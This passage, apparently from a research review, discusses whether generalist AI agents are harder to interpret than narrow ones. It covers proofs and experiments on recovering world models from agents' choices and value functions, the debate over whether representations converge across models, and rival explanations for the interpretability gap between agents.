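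But the agent cannot train on that many goals either. If it succeeds at goals it has never seen, it has to reuse what it learned from others. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalization comes from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning, and Driscoll and colleagues found such sharing in a network trained on 15 tasks. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that generalize least. For example, a robot might need 40 explanations if it stored a separate movement, tied to fixed coordinates, for each of 40 tasks.

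An explanation of one case can also fail to apply to another, even within a single task, as Lin and colleagues found when they compared two moves in the same chess position. Whether it applies seems to depend on how much computation the cases share, and a narrow agent can share less across cases than a generalist.

### Why a competent generalist must contain a world model

Competence at many goals may even guarantee that an agent has a world model to find. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that anyone who can query its policy can recover this knowledge. Their world model is an estimate of each transition probability p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

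The theorem assumes that the environment has at least two actions and a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change, and every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent receives a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then immediately turn on the dishwasher", or several such sequences joined by "or".

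The agent does not have to be perfect, but for every goal it must satisfy

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what kind of network it uses. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

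√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.037 when n is 401. With δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to do only a tenth as well as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 101. Competence at longer goals therefore makes up for a high failure rate.

The recovery procedure relies on the agent's choice between two bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability p that turning a stiff handle opens a door:

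1. Choose a number of trials N, such as 10, and some other action b. Call turning the handle a.
2. Give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can start with action a and then try the door 10 times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can start with action b and then try the door 10 times, with the door opening more than k times.
3. Look only at the agent's first action, which shows which of the two outcomes it is pursuing.
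4. Increase k until the agent switches from b to a, and call this value k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½)/N. Repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

If the door really opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent chooses b when k is 2, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%. When k is 3 it chooses a, because the chance of at most three openings is 65%. So k* is 3, and the estimate is 0.25. More trials give a finer estimate but require a longer goal, since N trials correspond to 2N + 1 subgoals.

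The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. If pulling opens a door 90% of the time and pushing 80%, the agent should pull, and it should also pull if the figures are 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the value of any single transition probability.

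They also tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The error stayed low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so while the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, it doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model will develop one.

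*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence for agents that learn value functions. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent values a move at 0.729. If the move earns no immediate reward, it must lead to a square worth 0.729/0.9, or 0.81. If two squares are worth 0.81 because both are two steps from the goal, the move's value doesn't show which one it leads to. But if the agent has also learned a second goal, which is one step from the first square and five from the other, the values for that goal can show which square it is.

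Letcher and colleagues needed one goal to recover the rules of FourRooms, a small grid world, almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. They needed four goals when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, four goals about position were enough. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had never trained to do. The better an agent performed, the more accurate its recovered model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

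By contrast, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy that is optimal for one reward holds only partial information about its environment. In this respect, researchers can recover more from an agent with many goals than from a narrow one. But the method of Letcher and colleagues needs the agent's value estimates, which a robot trained purely by imitation does not have.

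### What a recovered world model leaves out

The theorem recovers the environment's dynamics but not the agent's goals, which the researcher supplies. Recovering the dynamics would add little for XLand, because its developers already know the rules of the simulator they wrote. The urgent questions about an agent are often about its goals. Someone who knew exactly where each move takes the mouse in the maze still could not say whether it would go to the cheese or the corner.

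The theorem also does not recover the agent's own internal model of the world. Richens and colleagues say they aimed to prove that the agent has learned the true dynamics, not to find the model it uses to choose actions, and that their result does not show that it plans. The information must be somewhere in the activations, since the policy depends on them, but it may not be in a form anyone can read. An agent may also fail to act on what it has computed, as Leela does in its forgotten puzzles.

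The proof also requires a peculiar kind of competence. Cifuentes proves a version for deterministic agents that uses much simpler goals. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, provided δ is below 0.5. But this extension works even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, such an agent can achieve the goals in the proof as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no time limit. It only has to calculate which of two bets has better odds, and a robot could be very good at housework without being good at that. If the goals referred to what the agent observes rather than to hidden states, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

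Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% once goals are long enough. They therefore propose checking one transition at a time. On a shopping website, for example, an agent may need an accurate model of logging in and paying but not of most other pages. For a transition that passes the check, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and another depends on the failure rate. However, the check requires the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to test what an agent knows about a familiar environment but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

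### Do more tasks make networks alike?

If networks trained on many tasks developed similar representations, explaining one network might make the next easier to explain. Huh and colleagues gave a reason to expect such similarity when they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should make networks' representations more alike.

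Their evidence comes from vision models and language models. They took a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model, and the ten other captions whose activations in the language model were most similar to those of the picture's own caption. If three of those ten captions belong to pictures among the ten, the overlap is 0.3. More capable models had more overlap.

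Other researchers challenged this evidence in 2026. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance agreement. The trend with model size remained for near neighbours but largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement of inputs, so they concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge. Koepke and colleagues used larger collections of pictures and found that the overlap fell sharply unless they also counted more neighbours.

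In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both criticisms. Gröger and colleagues had taken the best score over all pairs of layers, and correcting a best score for chance can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, this correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. As for the collapse, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger collection, so matching them is a stricter test. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

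None of this is direct evidence about agents, because the models had not learned to act. The studies also compared models by size and capability, not by number of tasks. Even if two agents converged on the same representation, it might be one that nobody understands. For now, the hypothesis justifies testing whether features carry over from one generalist agent to another, but not assuming that they do.

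### Rival explanations and the agents that could test them

The transparency gap may instead come from differences that often accompany generality. Researchers can test whether one of these differences explains the gap by comparing a narrow agent and a generalist agent that are alike in that respect. If they still understand the narrow agent much better, that difference cannot account for the whole gap.

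| Rival explanation | Narrow agent | Generalist agent | Main remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | AlphaZero | Gato | Size, inputs, training |
| Size | Chess transformer, 270 million parameters | Later XLand agent, 265 million parameters | Inputs, training, access |
| Missing labels | Capture the Flag agent | Earlier XLand agent | Tasks, design, possibly size |
| Pixels or symbolic boards | Capture the Flag agent | Earlier XLand agent | Tasks, design, possibly size |
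| Imitation or reward | Maia (imitation) | OpenVLA (imitation) | Size, inputs |
| Research effort | None | None | |

DeepMind does not appear to have released the weights of Gato or either XLand agent, which keeps outside researchers from studying some of the most important generalist agents. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights either, but researchers with inside access probed it, and outsiders studied its open counterpart, Leela. The XLand agents seem to have no counterpart that outsiders have examined as closely. Lack of access can't explain why OpenVLA, whose weights are public, is less well understood than the maze agent.

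The available evidence suggests that how completely researchers can explain a network is more closely related to its size than to the number of tasks it performs. Researchers seem to have probed the chess transformer more closely than the XLand agent of about the same size, but no one has recovered an algorithm from either. Among narrow agents, explanations become less complete as networks grow. Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of how a small Sokoban agent plans, while Jenner and colleagues found only parts of the look-ahead in Leela, a chess network with 109 million parameters. Chess is also harder to play than Sokoban, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Driscoll and colleagues explained a good deal about a network that performs 15 tasks but has only 256 units.

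The Capture the Flag agent and the earlier XLand agent are the best-matched pair. DeepMind trained both by reinforcement learning in three-dimensional worlds seen in the first person, and the simulators can supply labels for both. Researchers understand the two agents almost equally well, although this may be only because nobody has studied either very deeply.

The form of the input seems to affect interpretability even among narrow agents. The maze agent and the Sokoban agent are both small and learned from reward, but researchers have recovered a planning algorithm only from the Sokoban agent. The layout of the Sokoban board makes plans easy to locate, whereas the maze agent's network must first extract the maze from an image. The Sokoban agent also has a memory, so the input is not the only difference between them.

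Agents trained by imitation can still be interpreted. Researchers have steered two of them, Maia and OpenVLA. For a cleaner test, *200 COP in MI* proposes training a second network to copy the outputs of an agent trained by reward, then reverse-engineering both. The task and behaviour would be nearly the same, and only the training would differ. The post guesses that the copy would be easier to understand, because reinforcement learning may leave behind obsolete mechanisms that were useful early in training. If that is right, learning by imitation should make robot policies easier to explain, unless it also encourages them to memorize movements.

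Research effort is the hardest explanation to test, because no two agents have received equal attention. Many researchers have built on one another's work on chess networks, whereas the main study of the XLand agent's activations was part of a larger paper about training it. Language models are generalists and have received more attention than any game-playing agent, yet no one has explained how one carries out a long task. This does not settle whether effort explains the gap, because most of that work concerned single responses.

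Teams of AI agents, like those in Du and Chung's Sokoban study, may let researchers hold effort constant. In the Procgen experiment, researchers could give identical teams the same budget to explain how the specialist and the 16-game agent each play CoinRun, then score the explanations by how well they predict the effects of changes inside each network.
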